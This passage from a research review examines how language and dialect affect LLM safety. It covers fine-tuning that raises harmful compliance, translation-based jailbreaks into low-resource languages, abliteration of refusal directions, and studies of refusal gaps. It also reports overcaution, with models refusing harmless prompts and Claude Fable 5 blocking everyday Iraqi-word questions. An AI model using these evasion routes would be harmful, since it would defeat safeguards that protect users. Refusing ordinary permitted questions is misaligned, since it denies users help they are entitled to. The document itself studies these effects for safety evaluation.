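At the gentle setting, fine-tuning Gemma on Hindi raised compliance by 27 points in Hindi and 15 in English. At the strong setting, it raised compliance by 25 points in Hindi and 47 in English. Fine-tuning on Portuguese raised compliance by 25 points in Portuguese and 7 in English at the gentle setting, and by almost equal amounts at the strong one. In this model, the tuning language changed more at first, and English caught up or overtook it as the update grew. A developer who fine-tunes gently and tests only in English would underestimate the damage in the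 tuning language.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Llama's and Qwen's compliance both changed more in English than in Hindi after gentle fine-tuning on Hindi.

### Larger rises in languages with more data

If scarce data made refusals fragile, compliance should rise most in the languages with the lowest resource class. Hawkins and colleagues tested this by calculating the rank correlation between each language's class and the factor by which compliance changed. The correlation is −1 if the two rankings are exactly reversed and 1 if they match. In the table, p is the probability of a correlation at least this strong in either direction if the two were unrelated.

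| Model | Tested in the tuning language | p | Tested in English | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.84 | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.70 | 0.035 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.23 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.77 |

All six correlations in the tuning language are positive, so compliance tended to rise more, or fall less, in languages with more data, contrary to what the scarcity hypothesis predicts.

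Only two of the six correlations are statistically significant. With nine languages, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to reach significance, so the other four results don't rule out a relationship. But the table contains twelve tests. A standard correction for the six in the tuning language would leave only Llama's 0.84 significant, and a correction for all twelve would leave none. The six results also aren't independent, because every model learned from the same translations.

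The languages cover a narrow range of classes. English, Chinese and Spanish are in class 5, Portuguese and Hindi in class 4, and Danish, Greek and Tagalog in class 3. Irish is the lowest, in class 2, and the experiment includes no class 1 language such as Tajik.

Irish also had the worst fine-tuning data. Native speakers reviewed a tenth of each dataset and judged 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate, compared with 1% or 2% in every other language. They rated only 57% of the Irish examples and 59% of the Tagalog ones fully accurate. A small effect in these languages could therefore mean that the models learned little from poor text. The study does not report the correlations without Irish.

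Measurement was also weaker in Irish and Tagalog. The program that translated answers back into English preserved the meaning of 74% of answers in those two languages and at least 91% in the others. If translation errors hid the same share of harmful answers before and after fine-tuning, they would not change the ratio between the two rates of harmful answers. They might change it if fine-tuning altered how the models write Irish.

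A more serious problem is that these small models often complied less outside English even before fine-tuning. Gemma 3 1B complied with 30% of harmful requests in English but only 17% in Hindi. Ivanova found the reverse in a larger Qwen model, which complied much more in low-resource languages. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that compliance may have risen after fine-tuning partly because the quality of the models' non-English answers improved. A model that has learned to write coherent Portuguese can give more harmful answers in Portuguese, even if it is just as inclined to refuse.

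That would also help explain the positive correlations. A thousand examples may be enough to enable a model to answer in a language it partly learned in pretraining, but not in one it barely learned. The correlations would then reflect the models' ability to answer more than the strength of their refusals.

Lost ability can also explain falls in compliance. After fine-tuning, Qwen3 0.6B complied less with harmless instructions too, which suggests that it was failing in general. After five passes through the data, compliance with harmful requests often dropped to zero, which the paper attributes to collapsing ability. Because the study doesn't count invalid answers separately, Qwen's fall in compliance from 42% to 5% in Hindi may not mean that it became safer.

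These problems leave the result too weak to show that plentiful data make refusals more fragile. But the study also doesn't support the idea that fine-tuning disrupts refusals most easily in lower-resource languages.

### Smaller internal shifts, larger changes in behaviour

Hawkins and colleagues found that the fine-tuning that changed a model most internally did not change its behaviour most. To measure the internal change, they recorded each model's activations at the end of 44 harmful requests and 44 harmless ones, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average. The result is an arrow from harmless to harmful, closely related to the refusal direction, which researchers use to explain how models refuse. Hawkins and colleagues then measured how far fine-tuning moved this arrow in a layer about 80% of the way through the model.

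Fine-tuning on English moved the arrow furthest in five of the six models. Yet it often changed the compliance rate on English requests less than fine-tuning on any other language did.

Whether compliance rose or fell depended on the model. In both Llama models, compliance rose most when the shift was smallest. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, refusals were more common after small shifts, but moved back towards the original rate with larger ones. The two smallest models, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, showed no consistent relationship. Hawkins and colleagues propose that a small shift leaves a model uncertain how to respond, and that some models then tend to comply while others tend to refuse.

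A simpler explanation is that English fine-tuning may shift the model's internal states a long way, but mostly parallel to the boundary between states that lead to refusal and those that lead to compliance. If a request is 1 unit inside the refusal side, a shift of 5 units parallel to the boundary leaves the decision unchanged, while a shift of 1.5 units straight across it turns the refusal into compliance. Measuring only the length of a shift can't show its direction.

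The evidence for either explanation is weak. The comparison has only nine points per model, one for each language, so a single unusual language can create or hide a trend. The distances also come from a two-dimensional summary that captures between 65% and 78% of the variation. To show that a shift causes the change in behaviour, researchers would have to move the activations directly and see whether compliance changes.

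### Adapting a model to a new language

Many developers fine-tune a model to improve it in one language, using far more than a thousand examples. *Tongue-Tied* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) found that training on harmless text in Newari, a low-resource language of Nepal, can weaken a model's safety training. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, says that researchers have reported this risk but seldom evaluated it.

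In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They tested each model on MultiJail's harmful requests in the language it had been fine-tuned on, and used Gemma 3 and Qwen3Guard to judge whether each answer was unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in each language before and after fine-tuning.

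| Model | Judge | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 | 37.8 → 57.9 | 42.8 → 50.0 | 55.9 → 58.5 | 47.4 → 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3Guard | 36.1 → 54.8 | 36.6 → 36.9 | 14.7 → 17.8 | 42.8 → 41.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 | 10.7 → 44.6 | 32.0 → 36.8 | 72.9 → 73.4 | 50.0 → 52.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3Guard | 11.0 → 40.1 | 17.0 → 20.1 | 27.2 → 27.9 | 33.5 → 41.2 |

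By far the largest rises are in Korean, which has the most data of the four languages, though Shin and Hwang present the results as evidence of a safety problem in low-resource languages. With Gemma as the judge, the average rise in the other three languages was 3.9 points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen.

In Llama, the training settings may explain the difference. The learning rate for Korean was ten times that for Swahili and six times that for Bengali and Telugu, so the Korean weights probably changed more. But in Qwen, Korean, Bengali and Telugu had the same learning rate, and unsafe answers rose by 34 points in Korean, compared with 5 in Bengali and 3 in Telugu. Korean is the most affected of these three on all four scales used for the invented example. The training text is still a confound, since each language had its own mix of datasets.

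The Swahili figures are hard to interpret. Gemma judged 73% of the original Qwen model's Swahili answers unsafe, while Qwen3Guard judged 27% unsafe. Human annotators checked 50 answers per language, after translation into Korean. Qwen3Guard agreed with them on every Korean answer but only 70% of the Swahili ones, and Gemma agreed on 88% of the Korean answers and 64% of the Swahili ones. With errors this common, an apparent rise of one or two points in Swahili is weak evidence that the model changed.

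Adapting a chatbot to another language sometimes seems to improve its scores on safety tests. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024), Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues adapted chatbots to seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Sinhala. They added words and word pieces from each language to the model's vocabulary and continued training on up to 250,000 documents of plain text. To limit forgetting, they trained only the parts of the model closest to its input and output.

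After adaptation, the models generally did better on translated tests of truthfulness and of whether they assign higher probability to benign sentences than to hateful ones. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose truthfulness score fell by 14 points under plain adaptation. These tests don't measure refusals, and a model can score higher just by getting better at the language. Plain adaptation also greatly lowered scores for following English instructions. Averaging the adapted weights with the original ones, and restoring the markers that structure a conversation, recovered 13 or 14 points.

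*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar et al., 2025) tested ten models on harmful requests in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Models built for Indonesia often gave unsafe answers, especially outside formal Indonesian. The paper didn't compare these models with the ones they were adapted from, so we can't tell how much of this came from adaptation. Further training on about 2,000 safe answers in formal Indonesian made Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model, significantly safer while preserving its performance on other tasks.

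English safety data can also prevent some of the damage, at least in Korean. When Shin and Hwang mixed English safety examples into the Korean training data, Qwen3 8B gave unsafe answers to 11.4% of requests instead of 44.6%, as scored by the Gemma judge. In Swahili, the same approach left the rate almost unchanged at 73.0%.

They also tested a repair that needs no further training. It combines layers from the language-trained model with layers from a copy trained on English safety examples, and averages the layers where neither model has clearly changed more. In Qwen, this lowered the rate of unsafe answers to 6.4% in Korean but left it at 74.3% in Swahili. In Llama, it lowered the rate from 57.9% to 12.8% in Korean and from 58.5% to 48.8% in Swahili. *BYOL* (2026), which adapts models to low-resource languages, likewise reports that merging weights helps preserve safety behaviour learned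 in English but is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages.

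## Asking the same thing in a low-resource language

Prompting a model in Yoruba instead of English changes only the input, unlike compression and fine-tuning, which alter the model. Its effect is the gap in behaviour between the two languages. As Lemofouet and colleagues recount, researchers in 2023 reached a 79% success rate against GPT-4 by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, compared with under 15% in high-resource ones. A second study found harmful answers about three times as common in low-resource languages. In work from 2025 and 2026, the gap ranges from very large to negative, partly because researchers differ in how they count answers that neither refuse nor help.

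### Twelve languages and nine models

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu et al., 2025) tested nine models with 45,000 prompts in 12 languages and gave each model a vulnerability score, where lower is safer. Half of the score comes from a quiz in which the model picks out the unsafe prompts from a list of five. The other half is the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests, as judged by OpenAI's moderation tool and open safety classifiers. The table shows six of the models. *LinguaSafe* classes Thai and Hungarian as medium-resource and Malay and Bengali as low-resource, based on their shares of Common Crawl.

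| Model | English | Thai | Hungarian | Malay | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 5.9 | 28.3 | 26.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 18.6 | 30.5 | 19.9 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.6 | 31.9 | 31.6 | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.7 | 33.6 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.6 | 20.6 | 26.7 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 38.7 | 34.3 | 33.0 | 47.0 |

English had the lowest score of all 12 languages in four of the nine models. Bengali had the highest score in three, but Malay scored lower than English in three. Compared with its English score, Claude's score was twice as high in Hungarian and less than half as high in Thai, although the two languages are in the same resource tier. Claude also wrongly flagged more harmless prompts in Thai, so its low Thai score may reflect general caution more than good judgement.

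These scores do not isolate the effect of language, because some of the prompts come from each language's own forums and social media. The Hungarian prompts therefore differ from the English ones in content as well as language. Using only translated prompts would avoid this problem, but the translations can contain errors. When Ning and colleagues checked 500 prompts in each low-resource language, they found errors in 71% of a language model's unrevised Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. Several rounds of revision reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. Without such checks, a study may be measuring how models respond to mistranslated prompts.

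*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) treated human annotators' judgements as final whenever they disagreed with an automatic judge. Safeguards outside English were only slightly weaker than those in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and strongest against violations of intellectual property.

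### Fourteen prompts per language

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports a much larger gap for four West African languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers. Each rate comes from just 14 prompts, so the table adds a 95% confidence interval, calculated after rounding each rate to the nearest whole number of refusals.

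| Language | Reported refusal rate | Nearest count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 13 of 14 | 69% to 99% |
| Yoruba | 55% | 8 of 14 | 33% to 79% |
| Igbo | 50% | 7 of 14 | 27% to 73% |
| Hausa | 40% | 6 of 14 | 21% to 67% |
| Igala | 35% | 5 of 14 | 16% to 61% |

The difference between English and Igala is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.4% of the time. But the differences among the four African languages could easily be due to chance, and Faruna relies on the order of those four to argue that refusals weaken as a language's online presence shrinks.

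The gap may also come from the framing of the prompts rather than their language. The English prompts ask for harmful information directly, while the others set the request in a cultural context, such as a royal court or a collection of folklore. Faruna acknowledges that such framing increases compliance in English too. A fair comparison would need English prompts with the same framing.

The scoring also favours English. Faruna's software looks for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it can count a refusal written in Igala as compliance. It treats any answer of fewer than 20 words as a refusal, which could hide some compliance.

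### Native speakers judge the answers

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) collected 400 harmful English prompts, more than half of them newly written about Nigerian situations, and produced versions in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers of each language judged whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt.

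The table gives percentages for English, Yoruba and Pidgin, in that order. They come from a sample of about 120 answers per model and language.

| Model | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 |
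| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 0 / 8 | 34 / 11 / 46 | 82 / 8 / 50 |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 60 / 25 / 48 | 68 / 28 / 52 |

Anyanwu and colleagues measure the gap by subtracting the rate of harmful answers in English from the rate in the other language. In Yoruba, the gap ranges from +23 points for GPT-4o Mini to −35 for Aya 101, which Cohere trained on 101 languages. With 120 answers per language, these differences have standard errors of 3 to 6 points. GPT-4o Mini's gap is much too large to be chance, but Gemini's gaps (−7 in Yoruba and −1 in Pidgin) are small enough to be noise.

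The change in refusal rates between languages also depended on the type of request. On average, the models refused 40% of requests for political manipulation in English, 32% in Pidgin and 12% in Yoruba. They refused 52% of requests for harmful instructions in both English and Pidgin.

Gemini's results also show that a low refusal rate need not mean a high compliance rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 55% of the Yoruba prompts, the same rate Faruna reports for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 6% of its answers were harmful. The other 39% were neither refusals nor harmful. Faruna counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, which would have put compliance at 45%.

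### When a model does not understand the request

Aya 101 gave far fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English, but it never refused a Yoruba prompt. If a model must understand a request to answer it harmfully, we can split the rate of harmful answers into two factors:

share harmful = share understood × share of understood requests answered harmfully

For Aya, this gives 0.68 × 0.88 = 0.60 in English and 0.28 × 0.89 = 0.25 in Yoruba. The second factor hardly changes, so the entire 35-point fall comes from the model understanding fewer requests.

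A more capable model can therefore look less safe on a benchmark that reports only harmful answers. Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts in Yoruba, where it understood 8%, and to 28% in Pidgin, where it understood 87%. Teaching it Yoruba could raise its rate of harmful answers in that language from 1% towards 28% without making it any less inclined to refuse.

The split is only approximate because the annotators scored harm and understanding separately. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers more often (11%) than it showed understanding (8%). It sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and the annotators may have judged a repeated ethnic insult harmful. GPT-4o Mini appears to understand Yoruba better than English, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English prompts, and the annotators probably did not count many of those refusals as understanding.

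In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated refusal from misunderstanding in two other ways. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests in seven languages, each with the URL of a web page that would help with the task. Each model first decided whether to open the page and then wrote its answer. Harmful answers were common even in English, probably because the pages supplied the harmful information.

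In four small open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, the harmful share of answers fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Nawal and colleagues had an automatic judge sort the harmless answers into refusals and failures. The models were no more likely to refuse in these four languages than in English, with refusals staying at about 25% of all answers. But they were less competent, and failed answers, such as generic or incoherent text, rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

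In a separate test, the same models had to summarise in English what each request asked for. They succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four lower-resource languages. Nawal and colleagues then compared these results with the harm ratings, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. For requests that a model understood in translation, the harmful share was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the lower-resource languages. For requests that it did not understand in translation, the share fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the lower-resource languages.

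No human checked how the harmless answers were sorted, so the sorting is less certain than the understanding test. Nawal and colleagues did have native speakers check the judge's harm ratings, and they agreed with its exact scores 85% of the time in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. The team had no native speakers for the other four languages.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often answered harmful requests in lower-resource languages while still answering harmless ones. This suggests that the problem is specific to refusals, because a model that was simply failing in the language should handle harmless requests badly too.

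### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse too much, and this too varies by language. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in English and 11 other languages. It used safe prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). One model refused 6.4% of these prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages, while its refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. The other model refused too few harmful requests outside English, a difference that a single combined safety score would have hidden.

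Safety training can make a model less useful, most visibly through over-refusal, but it may also make the model's answers less detailed. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure the total loss of usefulness. They compared four large open models with "abliterated" copies, from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. GPT-5-mini judged whether the original or the copy gave more helpful answers to prompts from XSTest and two similar collections. The "safety cost" is how often the abliterated copy won, with ties counting as half a win.

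| Model | Safety cost in English | Average in five other languages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

(The five languages are Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.)

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the drawbacks of safety are consistently greater for people who write in other languages than for English speakers. Their averages support this for two of the four models. In Llama there was almost no difference, and in Qwen3 the drawbacks were greater in English.

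The word "cost" is also misleading for Gemma and Qwen2.5. On average, the judge preferred the original, safety-trained model in every language (a value below 50%), but by a smaller margin outside English. Safety training may have harmed answers more in other languages, or removing the refusal direction may have harmed English answers more.

A control experiment favours the first explanation. On 300 ordinary instructions that shouldn't trigger safety behaviour, the difference between English and the other languages shrank to +6.2 points in Gemma and disappeared in Qwen2.5. If abliteration had done more general damage in English, the difference should have persisted. Answer length explains part of the original difference, since comparing only answers of similar length reduced the differences to +13.3 and +8.0 points.

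Refusals explain some of the remaining difference. On one collection, Gemma refused 1% of the harmless prompts in English and 5% to 10% in seven other languages. But on the two easier collections, extra refusals were too rare to explain most of the difference. When both copies answered, an automatic judge most often cited how practical or complete the preferred answer was.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's cost is low outside English because its safety training fails to take effect there. Their figures give little support for this explanation. Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of MultiJail's harmful requests in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the five other languages. None of the languages in the experiments has as little data as Yoruba.

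### Has the gap narrowed in the strongest models?

In languages with plenty of data, the gap now looks small in many large models. Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 32B gave unsafe answers to at most about 10% of the MultiJail requests in every language Yoon and colleagues report for that test. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 7.9% in English and reached 16.2% in Vietnamese. Qwen3.5 rarely gave harmful answers in any of the languages Neuwinger and colleagues tested.

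Developers do not always test their models in languages other than English. In August 2025, Anthropic ran the single-turn safety tests for Claude Opus 4.1 in English only, according to its *Claude 4 1 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In April 2026, Anthropic published a *System Card* for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 8*, an online summary of that card's appendix, reports that the model gave harmless answers to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between seven languages. The model refused 0.06% of harmless requests.

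The seven languages were Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, all in resource class 4 or 5, so the result provides little evidence about Yoruba or Tajik. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the quality of the model's output varies by language.

Nawal and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2025 and two fairly large open ones. The table shows the percentage of all requests that ended in a harmful answer, calculated by multiplying how often a model opened the web page by how often it then answered harmfully.

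| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Swahili | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 18 | 16 | 29 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 21 | 21 | 37 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 45 | 43 | 46 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 36 | 33 | 34 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 11 | 24 | 18 | 22 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26 | 37 | 28 | 29 | 26 |

Both Claude models were about six times as likely to give a harmful answer in Igbo as in English. The rate of harmful answers also roughly doubled in Chinese for both Claude models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5, even though Chinese is one of the best-resourced languages. In Gemma 4, Chinese was the only language with a clear increase. Scarce data alone does not easily explain these differences.

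Much of the increase in Igbo came from the decision to open the page, which the software records without needing a judge. Across the four commercial models, the share of harmful requests for which the model opened the page rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. For harmless requests, it stayed near 95% in both languages. The models were therefore worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo, rather than more willing to open pages in general. Bad translation explains little of the increase. Across all ten models, it shrank only from 27.5 to 23.3 points when Nawal and colleagues kept just the requests whose translations passed their strictest check.

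The language of the answer had a separate effect. In another experiment, the commercial models received English requests with translated web pages. Translating the page alone did not consistently increase harm. Requiring the model to answer in the page's language rather than English raised the share of harmful answers by 12.3 percentage points for Chinese and Hindi, but by only 1.4 points for Igbo and Swahili, a rise that could be due to chance. Across all four languages, about half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals when the model had to reply in English.

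## Dialects and non-standard varieties

A model that has learned a standard language has also learned most of the vocabulary and grammar it needs for that language's dialects. Testing dialects therefore helps to separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from the effect of not having learned the language, which is hard to do with Yoruba or Tajik.

Small differences can still disrupt the input. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and rare spellings break into more of them. Llama 2 reads *heute*, the standard German word for "today", as a single token, but splits the South Tyrolean form *heinte* into *he* and *inte* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2026, *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*). In the paper's samples, Italian words averaged 1.82 tokens in the standard language and 2.14 in dialects. The Arabic average hardly changed, from 5.43 to 5.46, because Llama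 2 already splits standard Arabic almost into single letters.

Some dialect words look like unrelated standard ones. Iraqi *hwaya* means "many", while standard Arabic *hiwaya* means "hobby". Iraqi Arabic also has no standard spelling, so anyone writing a test in it has to choose one.

Developers rarely count dialects separately in their training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites one of the few estimates, that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The same research found that automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of it.

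### An Iraqi benchmark and its 15-point gap

In *Mizan*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) tested 27 systems on standard Arabic and on what they call an Iraqi track. Nine systems scored 100% on the standard track, but none exceeded 85% on the Iraqi one. Most systems scored 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi track, which the paper calls a dialect gap.

Most of that gap comes from a task found only in the Iraqi track. Both tracks have multiple-choice questions on comprehension and general knowledge, but in the Iraqi track models must also extract six details, such as the issuing authority and the reference number, from simulated official letters. No system scored above 56.4% on the letters. Typical mistakes were copying the whole hierarchy of offices from a letterhead instead of naming the issuing office, and inventing details that a letter left out. These mistakes come more from not following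 Iraqi administrative conventions than from misunderstanding dialect.

The Iraqi score is the average of three parts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first place with 84.9%. Even with the best score on the letters, each would need to average at least 99% on the other two parts to reach 84.9% overall. The leading systems therefore have almost no gap on the kinds of question that both tracks share.

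Weaker models may do slightly worse in Iraqi Arabic than in standard Arabic. Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.2% on the Iraqi track, which implies an average of at most 76% on comprehension and knowledge, compared with 80% in standard Arabic. But the standard track has only 40 questions, and they are not translations of the Iraqi ones, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily also conclude that models specialised in Arabic are really specialised in standard Arabic. Two such models, ALLaM 7B and SILMA 9B, scored about ten points below Ministral 8B, a general-purpose model, on the Iraqi track. However, the published scores show that they also trailed it by ten points in standard Arabic, 80% against 90%. The study also tested both specialised models only in 4-bit versions, not the uncompressed originals.

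### The same questions in six Vietnamese dialects

A better test changes only the dialect of the questions. Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, took 400 items in standard Vietnamese and had speakers from six regions rewrite each one in dialect. The items covered emotion recognition, logical inference, questions about a passage, and multiple-choice reading comprehension. Ten models scored an average of 2.8 points lower on the dialect versions.

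The results vary widely by region, which the average does not show. The table also gives the rewrites' perplexity relative to the standard version, a measure of how much harder they were for a small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, to predict.

| Dialect group | Relative perplexity | Average points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.93 | −0.4 (a gain) |
| Southern | 1.49 | 1.8 |
| South-Central | 1.90 | 2.4 |
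| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | 2.2 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | 4.7 |
| Quang Binh to Thua Thien Hue | 3.33 | 6.2 |

Accuracy fell most in the dialects that the small model predicted least well. It did not fall in Northern Vietnamese, on which the written standard is largely based. This is consistent with the idea that models do worse on wording that is rare in their training data, though six groups are too few to rule out other explanations, such as faulty rewriting. Reviewers judged that 6.5% of the rewrites failed to preserve the original meaning and that another 21.4% only partly preserved it. Such errors could both raise perplexity and lower accuracy. The sampling also favoured items with many dialect-sensitive words, so the losses might be smaller on everyday text.

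Scores fell most on answering questions about a passage, by 9.8 points in the worst dialect group. In this task, the model had to match a question in dialect to a passage in standard Vietnamese. GPT-4o, the strongest model, lost only about one point on average across the six groups. Vistral 7B lost 1.5 points, but its small loss is less reassuring because it scored only 51% to begin with.

### Japanese and English dialects

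How much a dialect appears to lower a model's performance also depends on how researchers score the answers. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, had four models translate sentences from 20 Japanese dialects into English. Compared with the standard versions of the same sentences, written dialect lowered the models' scores by 14% to 28% on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, but by only 4% to 10% on BLEURT, which estimates similarity in meaning. GPT-4o had produced the reference translations from the standard sentences, so the comparison may favour standard input, especially on BLEU.

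Spoken dialect usually reduced performance more than written dialect did, with BLEU scores falling by between 22% and 36%. Part of that difference may come from the recordings. People spoke the dialect sentences, but a computer voice read the standard ones because no recordings of them existed. A synthetic voice may be easier for a model to follow, which would exaggerate the loss from dialect. The dialects that were hardest in writing also tended to be hardest in speech, and training on other dialect recordings generally reduced the loss.

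In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite three sets of questions in six varieties of English, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They report that accuracy fell by up to 20%, but that figure covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall.

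Measuring accuracy only on the questions a model answered correctly in standard English can be misleading. Gemma 2B scored 34.1% in both standard and Singaporean English on a general-knowledge test with four options per question. On the questions it had answered correctly in standard English, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points. Across the whole test, roughly 7 in every 100 answers went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right. The model was guessing on many of these questions, and any rewording would probably have changed some of its guesses.

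Across all questions, the losses were smaller. Singaporean English, the most affected variety, lowered scores by 0 to 5.6 points, depending on the model and the test. African American English lowered them by at most 3.6 points. A few grammatical features, including *y'all* and the omission of *is* or *are*, caused much of the loss. In the American dialects, one such feature often accounted for well over half of the loss on the questions where it applied.

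It is unclear whether automatic rewriting makes dialects look harder or easier than they are. The rewriting software takes its rules from eWAVE, a database of grammatical features in varieties of English. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) reports that native speakers found text based on such rules exaggerated and often old-fashioned. But Pan and colleagues cite a study in which African American English written by people lowered scores more than the software's version did.

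Models are also poor at telling English dialects apart. Oh and colleagues asked 17 models to identify nine national varieties and to choose a suitable reply in each. The best model averaged about 70%, and none reached 40% for Canadian English, which models tended to mistake for American. These errors matter if the user wants an answer in their own variety. They are weaker evidence that models misunderstand the user, because a model can answer a Canadian's question correctly without noticing that the user is Canadian.

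### Claude Fable 5 and the word for "good"

Mizan also found that Claude Fable 5 refused seven harmless questions about everyday Iraqi words, including *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good") and *chaykhana* ("tea house"). Anthropic's interface returned no text and labelled each request a violation of its rules on cyber content. The model refused the same seven questions in three runs. It refused nothing in standard Arabic, and the other 26 systems, including two Claude models from the same generation, refused nothing in either track.

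The paper is inconsistent about how many items were refused. It describes seven, which matches its overall refusal rate of 3.7% of 190 questions, but its headline rate of 12% comes from 6 of the 50 Iraqi comprehension questions. One of the seven may therefore belong to another part of the test.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily suggest, but did not test, that safety training had not covered Iraqi Arabic, so ordinary words looked abnormal and triggered a block. The other two Claude models lacked Fable 5's additional safety measures, which suggests that those measures caused the refusals. This doesn't show why the measures blocked these questions and not the other 44 comprehension questions, which were also in Iraqi Arabic. If an unfamiliar dialect were enough to cause a block, we might expect more blocks.

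The contrast with standard Arabic is also weaker than it looks, because the standard track has only 20 comprehension questions. If six refusals were distributed at random among all 70 comprehension questions, all six would be on Iraqi ones about 12% of the time. A simple experiment would be to ask for the meaning of the same words in standard Arabic, and to replace each word with a standard one in the original question. If only the questions containing the Iraqi word failed, the dialect explanation would be much stronger.

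### Refusals in Egyptian, Levantine and romanised Arabic

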